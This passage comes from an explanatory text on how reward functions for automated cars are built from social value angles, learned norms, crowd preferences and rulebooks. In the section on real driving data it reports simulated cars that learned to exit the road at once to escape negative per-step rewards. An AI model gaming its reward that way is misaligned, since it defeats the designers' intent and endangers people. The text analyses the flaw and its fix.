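The formula also has a flaw that did not show up in the tests. The collision penalty is part of the car's own reward, so it shrinks as the car becomes more altruistic. The direct penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 30 points at 0°, 5.2 at 80° and zero at 90°. The car would still lose any reward it could have earned from the rest of the crossing, which may be why no collisions occurred at 80°. But a designer would not want the penalty for hitting people to shrink as the car gives more weight to their interests. The penalty could be kept separate from both terms so that the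 angle doesn't affect it.

The angle also doesn't determine behaviour on its own. In a follow-up, *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) gave the car a more realistic and more cautious simulated pedestrian. Every policy then became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. Training had got stuck on the car's half of the reward, because a pedestrian who hangs back gives the car little chance to learn how much reward yielding brings. The researchers fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian who always crossed for the first half of training, then switching to the cautious one. The reward function stayed the same, so by the test from the four-way stop, the fault was in the training, not the objective.

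### What it costs the car behind

The pedestrian studies had no other traffic, so a car that stopped early delayed only itself. On a real road, another driver may be following. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated vehicles in California. It found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of cases, often because it did something they did not expect.

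The utility formula leaves that driver out. In the invented merge, suppose a car behind the highway driver gets a reward of 10 if the highway driver holds their speed, 8 if they ease off and 0 if they brake hard. The rewards of all three drivers then add up to 22, 24 and 13. The altruistic driver, who brakes hard, picks the worst total because the formula gives the ramp driver's convenience full weight and the follower's none. With three cars behind, each with the same rewards, even easing off is worse than holding speed, with a total of 40 against 42. Each extra car behind adds to the reward lost when the highway driver slows down for the ramp driver, and no value of θ corrects for this because the formula doesn't include the followers' rewards.

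Some researchers include other drivers in the automated car's reward. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a highway with four automated cars and twenty human-driven ones, where another vehicle had to merge from a ramp. Each automated car's reward combined its own driving performance with that of the vehicles around it, and gave more weight to nearby human drivers than to distant ones. A successful merge earned a much larger reward than anything else. The cars learned to cooperate. Some sped up while one slowed down and changed lanes to open a space.

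Toghi and colleagues call it a "fair critique" that this car holds up everybody behind it for the sake of one vehicle. But they found that automated and human-driven vehicles both travelled further on average than when the automated cars were egoistic. They also say the slowdown affected only a limited group of vehicles, because the gaps between the cars absorbed it.

This answers only part of the objection. In the simulator, a vehicle that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp, and with egoistic cars most human-driven merges failed. Much of the increase in distance may therefore come from avoided crashes. The average can also rise even if the few drivers directly behind the slowing car travel less far, so their distances would be a better test.

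The benefit also depended on whether the other automated cars were altruistic. When only one was, 74.4% of merges failed, compared with 12.2% when all of them were. Because the researchers designed the scene so that no car could make room alone, these figures don't apply to every merge. But in such traffic, a single altruistic car slows down the cars behind it and usually doesn't help anyone merge.

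The human drivers in these simulations followed fixed formulas, and the results depend on how aggressively those simulated drivers drive. When Valiente and colleagues trained altruistic cars among conservative drivers and tested them among aggressive ones, the cars performed poorly. They believe the cars had learned to rely on other drivers to make room. Training among moderate drivers or a mix of drivers worked better.

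*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of congestion at bottlenecks, defines the other party more broadly. A vehicle weighs its own delay against the extra delay its choice adds to the whole traffic system, including the queue behind. In the invented merge with three followers, a driver at 45° who counted everybody would hold their speed. *Learn2Drive* (2025) likewise uses the angle to let one automated car regulate the flow of traffic around it.

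To count everyone's interests, the car has to know what everyone wants, which it mostly can't observe. *SocialDriveGen* argues that a driver's altruism can realistically extend only to other people's safety and comfort, since the driver can't see their destinations or reasons. For example, a car can detect that the driver behind will have to brake, but not that they are about to miss a flight.

### Which angle is right, and who decides

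Toghi and colleagues looked for the best angle by training cars at many values between 0° and 90°. Neither extreme worked best. They defined the best angle as the one that minimised

ξ × share of runs with a crash + (1 − ξ) × share of runs with a failed merge

and set ξ to 0.5, so that neither measure would dominate. But this treats a missed merge as exactly as bad as a crash, and gives no weight to delays for the cars behind. A designer who considered a crash a hundred times worse might arrive at a different angle from the same simulations. The search finds the angle that best serves a set of priorities, and somebody has to choose those first.

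The best angle also depends on who else is at the junction. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes instructions for an AI driver at an intersection. They say that its angle and the other party's should add up to about 90°, so that one goes ahead and the other gives way. If the sum approaches 180°, both are too accommodating and efficiency becomes extremely low, so the AI should go first. If the sum approaches 0°, the AI should slow down. A sum of 90° doesn't always determine who goes first, because both cars could have an angle of 45°.

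The angle could be set by the passenger, the manufacturer or a regulator. Lowering it saves the passenger time but leaves strangers worse off, so passengers would probably choose increasingly selfish settings. A manufacturer can choose one value for a whole fleet, but a small change then affects everyone who meets those cars. A regulator could set limits, but 45° may not mean the same thing in two companies' software, because each company scores the two rewards in its own way. A rule about observable behaviour, such as how long a car may hold up traffic to let somebody in, would be easier to check.

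*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that developers instead identify in advance the situations where no option satisfies every goal, then rank the goals and specify when the vehicle may decide for itself and when it has to transfer control. This makes explicit the priorities that a single angle leaves implicit.

### Predicting other drivers without copying them

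One reply to these worries is that an estimated angle is only a forecast of how a driver will behave. A car that correctly identifies a competitive driver can give that driver more room without becoming competitive itself. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses the angle this way, to predict the paths of other road users. On this view, the recordings from Highway 101 provide a descriptive norm, and the car's own angle is a separate decision about how it ought to drive.

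The reply is right about the algorithm, but Schwarting and colleagues blur the distinction between estimating how much human drivers care about others and using that estimate as a target for the car. They define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably, and argue that this requires a car to act as much like a human as possible, including by competing harder during merges. They have a good reason, since other drivers need to predict the car just as it needs to predict them.

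Even a forecast used only for prediction affects how the car treats people. In the simulated left turn, the car waited for the two egoistic drivers and turned in front of the altruistic one. If it did the same every day, considerate drivers would do most of the braking and selfish ones would never have to. If drivers then stop giving way, as participants mostly did in the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, fewer drivers will have the altruistic angles that the car relies on. Giving the car a prosocial angle of its own would help, because it would then take into account how its turn affects the driver who slows down.

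## A task reward combined with a learned norm reward

In the lane-change and merging studies, engineers chose the features and the software learned only how to weigh them. Choosing features is harder for a norm such as slowing down near children, which depends on how old the children look, where they are facing and whether an adult is with them. But reaching a destination is easy to score, so some researchers write that reward by hand, learn a second reward from demonstrations of people following the norm, and train the agent on both.

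Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested an early version of this combined reward in a toy driving game with injured cats lying in the road. They deliberately left the task reward incomplete and added a term based on "human" trajectories, which were generated by a rule that avoided cats first and other cars second. The added term significantly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant difference in collisions.

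Wu and Lin's method still needed hand-made features. Peschl (2021) replaced these with neural networks and used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to learn the norm in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a two-page student paper from Delft University of Technology.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the human recordings and not from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

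1. The policy acts in simulation, and the software records what it does.
2. The discriminator practises telling these recordings from the human ones.
3. The software turns the discriminator's output into a reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks more human than machine-made.
4. The policy trains on that reward, so its behaviour becomes harder to tell from a person's.

An ordinary discriminator is useless as a reward once training succeeds. It can no longer tell the two apart, so D is 0.5 for every action. Fu and colleagues avoid this by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

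D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

The reward in step 3 equals f − log π, where f is a learned score and π is the probability that the policy picks the action. The software already has this probability.

Suppose people slow down near children 90% of the time and the untrained policy does so 30% of the time. If the discriminator has learned these frequencies perfectly, exp(f) equals the human frequency, 0.9.

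| Action | People | Policy | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Hold speed | 10% | 70% | 0.125 | −1.95 |

The policy slows down more and more often until it does so 90% of the time, at which point both rewards are zero. The score f is still about 2.2 points higher for slowing down than for holding speed, and engineers can use f to train another agent.

The score f reflects which actions people preferred in their own surroundings, which is not quite the same as what they wanted. A driver who wants the same thing might act differently on an icy road. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a term that absorbs the effect of the surroundings. They prove that the first part recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if actions have predictable results and the true reward also depends only on the state. In their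 simulations, the method matched plain adversarial imitation when the surroundings stayed the same and did far better when they changed. In his master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), Peschl used the same split but trained later agents on all of f, so the proof does not cover them.

### The burning warehouse

Peschl's test was a simple simulation with no cars in it. A robot moves around a small grid that represents a burning warehouse. Its task is to spend as many of its 100 steps as possible on one tile, which could stand for fighting the fire or calling for help. Lost workers wander the grid, and the robot can save them by reaching them before its steps run out. It gets no task reward for saving them, so it has to learn to do so from 10 demonstrations, in which the demonstrator mostly heads for the workers and neglects the tile.

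The combined reward for each step is

w × (f − log π) + (1 − w) × task reward

where w is the norm's share. (Peschl uses λ for this share in the short paper and for the task's share in the thesis, so w replaces both here.) The −log π part rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Peschl shows that maximising this total amounts to pursuing the task while paying a penalty for straying from the demonstrated behaviour.

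With w at 0.1, the robot both saved people and spent time on its tile. The demonstrators did not have to show it how to do the task, which would be useful where people know the norm but cannot do the task themselves. Peschl compared different values of w but did not compare his method with anyone else's, so the experiment does not establish that his method works better than Wu and Lin's.

The short paper describes the demonstrations as human. The thesis uses a slightly different warehouse, and Peschl generated its demonstrations with an agent trained on a hand-written reward of 1 point per person saved. The thesis experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover a norm that an engineer has written down. Real people are less consistent, and Peschl acknowledges that their demonstrations may differ from synthetic ones.

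### When the weight is wrong

The thesis shows more clearly how sensitive the robot's behaviour is to the weight w. With w at about 0.8, the robot reliably saved all six workers and spent the remaining time on its task. At 0.85 or above it spent significantly less time on the task, and at 0.75 or below it left some workers behind.

A good weight was 0.1 in one version of the warehouse and 0.8 in the other. The versions differ in details such as episode length and how the robot picks people up, but the gap still suggests that the weight means little on its own. It depends on the scale of the learned reward, which nobody chooses. Peschl trained on 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations, and the imitating agent learned to save nearly everyone in each case. But with few demonstrations, the discriminator memorised them, and the learned rewards then became larger in absolute size and varied more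 between training runs on the same data.

The same failure can occur when a car passes a school. In this invented example, most of the demonstrators were parents dropping off children, so the learned reward slightly favours stopping.

| Option | Task reward | Norm reward | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | −6 | 8.4 | 2.0 | −5.2 |
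| Slow down | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Stop until the children leave | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.85 |

When the learned norm reward has a weight of 0.1, the car drives past the children at full speed. Any weight between about 0.27 and 0.875 makes it slow down. At 0.95 it stops and waits for the children to go home, because the learned reward reflects the parents' errand as well as their caution.

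Suppose the engineers retrain on fewer demonstrations and the norm rewards come out ten times as large. With w still at 0.5, slowing down scores 13.5 and stopping scores 15, so a car that behaved well before retraining now stops and blocks the road. Peschl says that normalising the learned rewards can reduce this problem significantly, but normalising would not remove the parents' errand from the reward.

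Peschl argues that a hard limit on violations works badly when the software also has to learn how to score them, even though a limit, unlike a weight, stops progress from making up for a violation. In his example, one option has a violation score of 0 and another earns more reward but has a score of 1, with the limit set at 0.5. If the learned scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, his formula gives a 71% chance of picking the right option, a 16% chance that the violation looks acceptable, and a 13% chance that neither option does. Weighted sums have a drawback too, because some compromises between two goals are not the best choice at any weight.

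### When the norm depends on the context

Using a single w also means assuming that the norm matters equally everywhere. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a household robot that should respect privacy when entering the bathroom but not the kitchen. For a car, it mentions weather, accidents and road blocks as relevant context.

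Their method, CNIRL, separates the state, such as the agent's position, from the context, which affects the norms but which the agent does not control. The task and each norm have separate reward functions. A small neural network, the activation function, takes the state and context as input and assigns each reward function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent then maximises either the weighted sum of the rewards or only the reward with the largest weight. CNIRL learns the reward functions and the activation function together, adjusting both to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

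Guo and colleagues built two simulations and generated 500 expert trajectories for each:

- **Cocktail party:** a waiter on a 15-by-15 grid heads for the kitchen. It has to serve the nearest guest who wants something, and keep away from the guests when nobody does.
- **Marathon:** a supply car follows a faster runner along three lanes. It should go to a supply point if the runner stops there for a break, and avoid it if the runner is only passing through.

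Guo and colleagues compared CNIRL with three older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms (Bayesian, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood). With one guest or one supply point, all four learned to help every time. In the marathon, CNIRL never interrupted the runner, but the maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood versions never learned to stay away when the runner did not need them. With five guests or supply points, they tested only CNIRL and the Bayesian version, because the other two took too long to run. Both could serve the party, but CNIRL did better in the marathon.

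The older algorithms slow down because they treat every combination of contexts as part of the state. If each guest either wants something or does not, five guests give 32 combinations and ten give 1,024. The work in each round of learning grows with the square of that number. CNIRL instead solves one smaller problem per reward function. Assuming one function per guest and one for the task, the work compares as follows, with 1 as the cost of solving the task without any context:

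| Guests | Context included in the state | CNIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 11 |

The measured running times followed this pattern, growing exponentially for the older algorithms and linearly for CNIRL. The Bayesian version was still faster than CNIRL at the sizes Guo and colleagues tested, but they expect CNIRL to catch up as the number of guests grows.

The saving depends on the agent's actions not changing the context. This holds for a waiter, whose movements don't affect how thirsty a guest is. It can fail on a road, where a pedestrian may decide to cross because the car has slowed down.

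### Misreading the person at the kerb

During training in the marathon, CNIRL's supply car interrupted the runner whenever it mistook a runner who was passing through for one who needed help. A car makes a similar judgment about somebody standing at a crosswalk. If they want to cross, the car should yield. If they are waiting for a taxi, it should keep going so as not to hold up the traffic behind. Here are invented rewards for the two norms:

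| Action | Yield to people crossing | Keep traffic moving |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | −5 |
| Keep going | −10 | 5 |

The person wants to cross. If the activation function gives yielding a share of 0.9, stopping scores 4 and going scores −8.5, so the car stops. But if the person is looking at a phone and the function gives yielding a share of only 0.2, stopping scores −3 and going scores 2, so the car drives on even though both reward functions are right.

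The car stops whenever the share for yielding is above 0.4. At 0.45 it would therefore still stop if it used the weighted sum, but it would drive on if it followed only the norm with the larger share. The weighted sum takes into account that failing to yield is the worse mistake. It also means that the car will sometimes stop for people who are waiting for a taxi. (Waymo's school bus recall involves a real conflict of two norms.)

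By the test from the four-way stop example, the objective is at fault if the activation function has no input for where people are looking, but not if the camera failed to detect that the person had stepped forward.

### Demonstrators who disagree

In his short paper, Peschl assumes that the demonstrated norms are consistent with each other and warns that the learned reward would otherwise be inaccurate. If half the drivers stop for anyone near a crosswalk and half stop only for people who have stepped off the kerb, a single reward fitted to all of them may describe neither group.

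Peschl's thesis and *MORAL* (2022) follow up on this work by learning separate rewards from different demonstrators and then finding weights for combining them. A user chooses between pairs of behaviours, and the software updates its estimate of the weights after each choice. It aims for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that cannot do better by one demonstrator's reward without doing worse by another's. In the thesis, combining demonstrations with these comparisons needed less feedback than using either alone. The tests again took place in toy environments (the warehouse and a delivery task). Many policies can be Pareto-optimal, including ones that almost ignore one of the demonstrators, so the user who makes the choices largely decides whose norm prevails.

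### Tests on real driving data

Researchers have tried the learned part of this design on recorded traffic. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits a maximum-entropy reward to NGSIM freeway recordings. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) applied the adversarial method to recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, merges and intersections without signals. They let the learned policy drive every car in the test scenes for 10 seconds and compared it with behaviour cloning, a basic form of imitation learning.

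| Method | Typical position error | Cars that collided | Cars that left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

The adversarial policy predicted positions only slightly more accurately but crashed far less often. It was trained in simulation, so it could learn to recover from situations that the recordings did not contain.

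The learned reward also taught the simulated cars to leave the road immediately. The discriminator usually identified them as simulated, so on average they received a negative reward at every step, and leaving the road ended the episode. If a car loses 1 point per step, it loses 50 points by driving for 50 steps but only 1 by leaving at once. Konstantinidis and colleagues fixed this by adding 5 points to the reward at every step, which made staying on the road worthwhile. In his thesis, Peschl gave all episodes the same length to avoid a bias in the learned reward.

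The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes adversarial methods as particularly valuable for simulating traffic and lists more stable training with many agents as future work. Konstantinidis and colleagues used their policy only to predict other drivers and left out pedestrians and cyclists. They set the automated car's path by hand and did not combine the learned reward with a separate goal. They point out that a good prediction model has to reproduce tailgating and reckless driving, which an automated car should avoid. Peschl's method assumes that every demonstration follows the norm, so somebody would have to decide which drivers to learn from before using it on recorded traffic.

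## Asking people which drive was better

Someone who tailgates may still object to a video of a car tailgating, so people's judgments can convey a prescriptive norm that their driving does not. Learning from judgments also avoids having to decide which drivers are good enough to copy, though someone still has to choose whose judgments to use.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator. In a later session the students rode as passengers and rated four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and, without knowing it, their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% had misidentified it. A car that copied these students would have driven more aggressively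 than they wanted. Asking them to demonstrate the style they preferred might not have helped either, because many did not recognise their own driving.

Fifteen students are a small sample, and the significance test counted each student's answers on four tasks as separate data points. The result also varied by task. In one task, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, yet they preferred the car's style. One of them watched a replay of their own driving and complained that it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

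### Turning choices into a reward

Many of these methods have people compare drives rather than score them. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that comparisons are easier to collect, and that a car often has several feasible paths and must choose the most appropriate one.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the choices into a reward. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for training automated vehicles on ethical judgments, the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B is a logistic function of the difference between their total rewards, R_A and R_B:

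P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

In this invented example, ten people watch and vote on three drives in which a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The car squeezes past in the first drive, waits for a gap in the second, and stays behind all the way in the third.

| Comparison | Votes | Reward difference from these votes alone | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
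|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap, against squeeze past | 8 to 2 | 1.39 | 79% |
| Wait for a gap, against stay behind | 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 71% |
| Stay behind, against squeeze past | 6 to 4 | 0.41 | 61% |

The differences are slightly inconsistent, since 1.39 minus 0.85 is 0.54, not 0.41. The software therefore looks for the rewards that make all 30 votes most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, so it can set the reward for squeezing past to 0, which gives 1.33 for waiting for a gap and 0.44 for staying behind. In a real system, the reward is a function of what happens in the drive, such as the distance to the cyclist, so it can also score drives that nobody has judged.

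These rewards measure how much people agree that one drive is better than another, not how much better it is. If nine people in ten prefer a drive with a turn signal to one without, their rewards differ by 2.2 points. The difference is the same if nine in ten prefer a near miss to a crash. Unless people also compare the crash with the missing signal, the software can't learn from the votes that the crash is worse.

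### What a crowd found reasonable

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected such choices for Motional, a self-driving car company. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenes, with several drives per scene. Sixty-five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of videos of the same scene and picked the more reasonable drive. To take part, they had to report having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and pass a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

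People agreed strongly on many pairs but were close to evenly split on others. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, 45% of the pairs scored above 0.8 and 11% scored 0.2 or less. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about driving, but some may come from the videos, which did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The scenes had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the crowd never judged anything like the four-way stop.

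To describe the drives to software, experts wrote 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and staying in lane. Each rule has a score for how badly a drive violates it. The average drive broke four rules, so the software needed a way to determine which violations matter most.

### Rulebooks

In a weighted sum, a large enough violation of a minor rule can outweigh a violation of a major one. In the four-way stop formula, with a at 1,000 and b at 1, delaying other people by 1,000 seconds counts as much as a certain collision. (The case on hand-written rewards covers other errors in weighted sums.)

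In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe rulebooks, an alternative they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more than x.

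If the rules form a single ranked list, the software compares two drives on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then by second. In one example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the right side of a double line, so the car crosses the line, however far it has to drive over it to avoid the collision.

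A rulebook that strictly ranks collision risk first would also keep car A at the four-way stop forever, because any movement adds some risk. Engineers can avoid this by ignoring risks below a threshold. If progress is the next rule and the threshold is 0.0015, which is between the risk of yielding and the risk of pushing in, A yields and then goes. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, as with b.

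The priority order can also be partial, which leaves some rules unranked against each other. Censi and colleagues give an example with four ways of dealing with an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
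| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and path length the lowest. The rulebook doesn't rank staying in lane against keeping clear of the obstacle. Path a is therefore the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but b is not comparable with either c or d. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this because it gives every path a single number, so if b tied with both c and d, c and d would also have to tie.

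This lets a regulator specify only the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to developers. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook that each region extends with its own rules. Ideally, they say, national regulations would set the priorities after public discussion. Changing a priority can change how every car in a fleet behaves, as in Waymo's school bus recall.

### The experts' order against the crowd's choices

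Experts drew up a rulebook from the 14 rules without seeing any of the crowd's choices. The rulebook only partly ordered the rules and could not rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree trained on the choices decided those. Helou and colleagues compared the combination with models that learned entirely from the choices. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model picked the drive the crowd preferred overall.

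| Model | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with a small decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The logistic regression is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of the 14 violation scores as the reward. It did not meaningfully outperform the rulebook, given the uncertainties of two to four points in the overall figures. The median annotator agreed with the crowd on 84.1% of pairs, so the random forest predicted the majority's choice nearly as well as a typical annotator did.

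However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. In one pair of drives, the car hit another vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other, and 29 of 34 people preferred the drive in which it hit the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive higher because its top rule was to avoid hitting pedestrians. The random forest and the logistic regression ranked the drive in which the car hit the pedestrian higher. A developer could reasonably prefer the rulebook for that reason alone, even though the random forest was four points more accurate.

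The rulebook also made mistakes. In another pair, one drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side above leaving enough room, so it rated the close pass as better. All 14 annotators chose the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest using such choices to learn how small a violation must be for the car to ignore it.

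The choices also revealed that the experts had forgotten to include a rule requiring the car to give way to people on a crosswalk. Data can help rank the rules too, because 14 rules form 91 pairs, which allows up to 3⁹¹ rulebooks. But *The Reasonable Crowd* included no recordings of people driving, so it can't show whether ordinary demonstrations would have exposed the same gaps.

### Judgments from the pedestrian's side

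The crowd only watched videos of traffic. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students took part in it, using a keyboard to steer a pedestrian across a simulated road as an automated car approached. After each encounter, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. The car's reward had one term for each, and the ratings changed the shape of those terms. For the student's next encounter, the software chose the policy that matched the adjusted reward from 125 trained in advance.

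Over the first ten encounters, the median rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66. Position and steering improved, while the students had found the speed acceptable from the start. The cars were reset after every ten encounters, and from the third set onwards the ratings no longer improved significantly. The feedback made the automated cars less alarming, but their ratings stayed well below the median of 1.67 for cars that the researchers drove themselves.

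The policies were only partly trained, which may explain much of that gap. The students also gave low marks for speed when a car had drifted off course, so a rating for one feature partly reflected the others. Software that treats such a rating as a measure of that feature alone will adjust the wrong term.

### Training driving models on ratings

Waymo has published human ratings for software that plans a path directly from camera images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of rare situations, each 20 seconds long. The ratings cover 479 of them. For each of these, a trained rater selects three possible paths for the next five seconds, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each path out of 10. A path loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if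 a path has several faults.

The marks then determine a model's Rater Feedback Score. A plan that stays within a set distance of a rated path gets that path's mark. If it is off by e times that distance, where e is above 1, the mark is multiplied by 0.1^(e − 1). For example, a plan that misses a path rated 10 by 1.2 times the permitted distance gets 6.3. The formula uses whichever of the three paths gives the plan the most points and averages the results at three and five seconds. The score never goes below 4.

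*Poutine* (2025) used this score as a reward. Its 3-billion-parameter model first learned from recorded driving and captions, then trained by reinforcement learning on 416 of the rated examples. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99. Both versions led the leaderboard at the time, so most of the performance came from the earlier training. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists scores of 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published results, so small differences still separate the leading models.

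The ratings capture something that recordings miss. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the Rater Feedback Score and how closely a model matched the recorded car's path. One of the models that matched the path best had a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most of the others.

Safety had no separate measure. Xu and colleagues argue that counting collisions requires the position of every object, which is impractical with something like a flock of birds. But their score is a poor substitute:

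- **A single safety fault costs 2 points.** Read literally, a path with no other fault gets 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A real crash would probably involve several faults and lose more.
- **The permitted distance is generous.** At 11 metres per second or more, a plan can end up to 7.2 metres further along than the rated path after five seconds and keep the full mark. If the rated path stops 5 metres short of a parked truck, a plan that hits the truck could score 10.
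- **The minimum of 4 hides the worst plans.** A harmless turn down the wrong street and a plan that runs somebody over can both get 4.

*VL-DPO* (2026) also removes people from training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, generates the preference pairs, and the driving model learns from them without a separate reward model. The paper uses human ratings only to test the result. It reports two measures, the Rater Feedback Score and the distance from the recorded path, and neither counts collisions.

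### What the judges cannot see

Waymo's raters can step forward through a recording to see where everybody went. Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars and the automated car brakes in case a child follows. If no child appears, a rater who has seen that may mark the braking as unnecessary, though a careful driver would have done the same. Hiding the rest of the recording would prevent this, but then the rater couldn't check whether a path leads to a collision.

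The other road users in those recordings do not react to the path under review, and neither did those in the Motional simulations. A rater can therefore see a car cut in, but not how hard the driver behind would have to brake. The courtesy term in the freeway case measures this inconvenience, so these judgments are weakest on one of the most important norms.

Crashes are also rare in ordinary footage. Suppose a smooth car crashes once in every 1,000 drives and a more cautious one never does. Someone who watches 100 drives by the smooth car has a 90% chance of seeing no crash. If seven people in ten then prefer the smooth car's ride, the software learns that smoothness is worth 0.85 points more than caution, and more votes of this kind only make that estimate more certain.

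It is less clear that people favour smoothness over caution. The students in Basu and colleagues' study preferred the more defensive car, but the Motional annotators unanimously rejected a drive in which the car changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was off the road. Neither group could feel the car brake, and Helou and colleagues acknowledge that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation.

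Passengers may also want a car to drive in ways that other people would object to. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a driving model to individual drivers, and for two of the four it tested, the car accelerated harder and drove more aggressively. Those drivers may like that, but the people they overtake weren't asked.

Supporters of preference learning can answer some of these objections. Researchers can stage crashes in simulation, and about 14% of the Motional pairs included a crash. Helou and colleagues say training could give those pairs extra weight. They also recommend asking people to comment on each choice, which would help distinguish a vote for smoothness from a vote for caution. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly has people pick reasons from a fixed list, then trains the reward model to predict those reasons.

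Censi and colleagues propose to keep safety rules at the top of a rulebook and learn only lower-priority details from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They claim that the car can then adapt to local driving culture without compromising safety, even if somebody feeds it malicious data. This is the best answer to rare crashes, because the safety rules no longer depend on votes. But it assumes that the car can tell when it is about to break a top rule and that those rules are complete, even though the experts at Motional had left out crosswalks.

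The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that ratings depend on the instructions people receive and how the scene is presented. It recommends using ratings to supplement closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

Judgments can also come from people in a moving car. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses the moments when a human takes over from the software. It trains the software to avoid the driving in the six seconds before each takeover, and to imitate both normal automated driving and what the person did after taking control. The person sees the danger as it develops without knowing how it will end, which removes the hindsight problem. But only someone inside the car can take over, so a cyclist whom the car has just forced to brake still can't contribute a judgment.

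## Copying what most drivers do, and Tesla's rolling stops

An automated car can learn from the drivers around it at that moment, as well as from recordings and ratings. If every car ahead swerves at the same spot, there is probably something in the road, even if the automated car's own sensors haven't detected it. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) turned this idea into a reward term. But drivers also share illegal habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Tesla's cars once rolled through stop signs too, although they had not learned to do so from human drivers.

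### A reward for agreeing with the traffic

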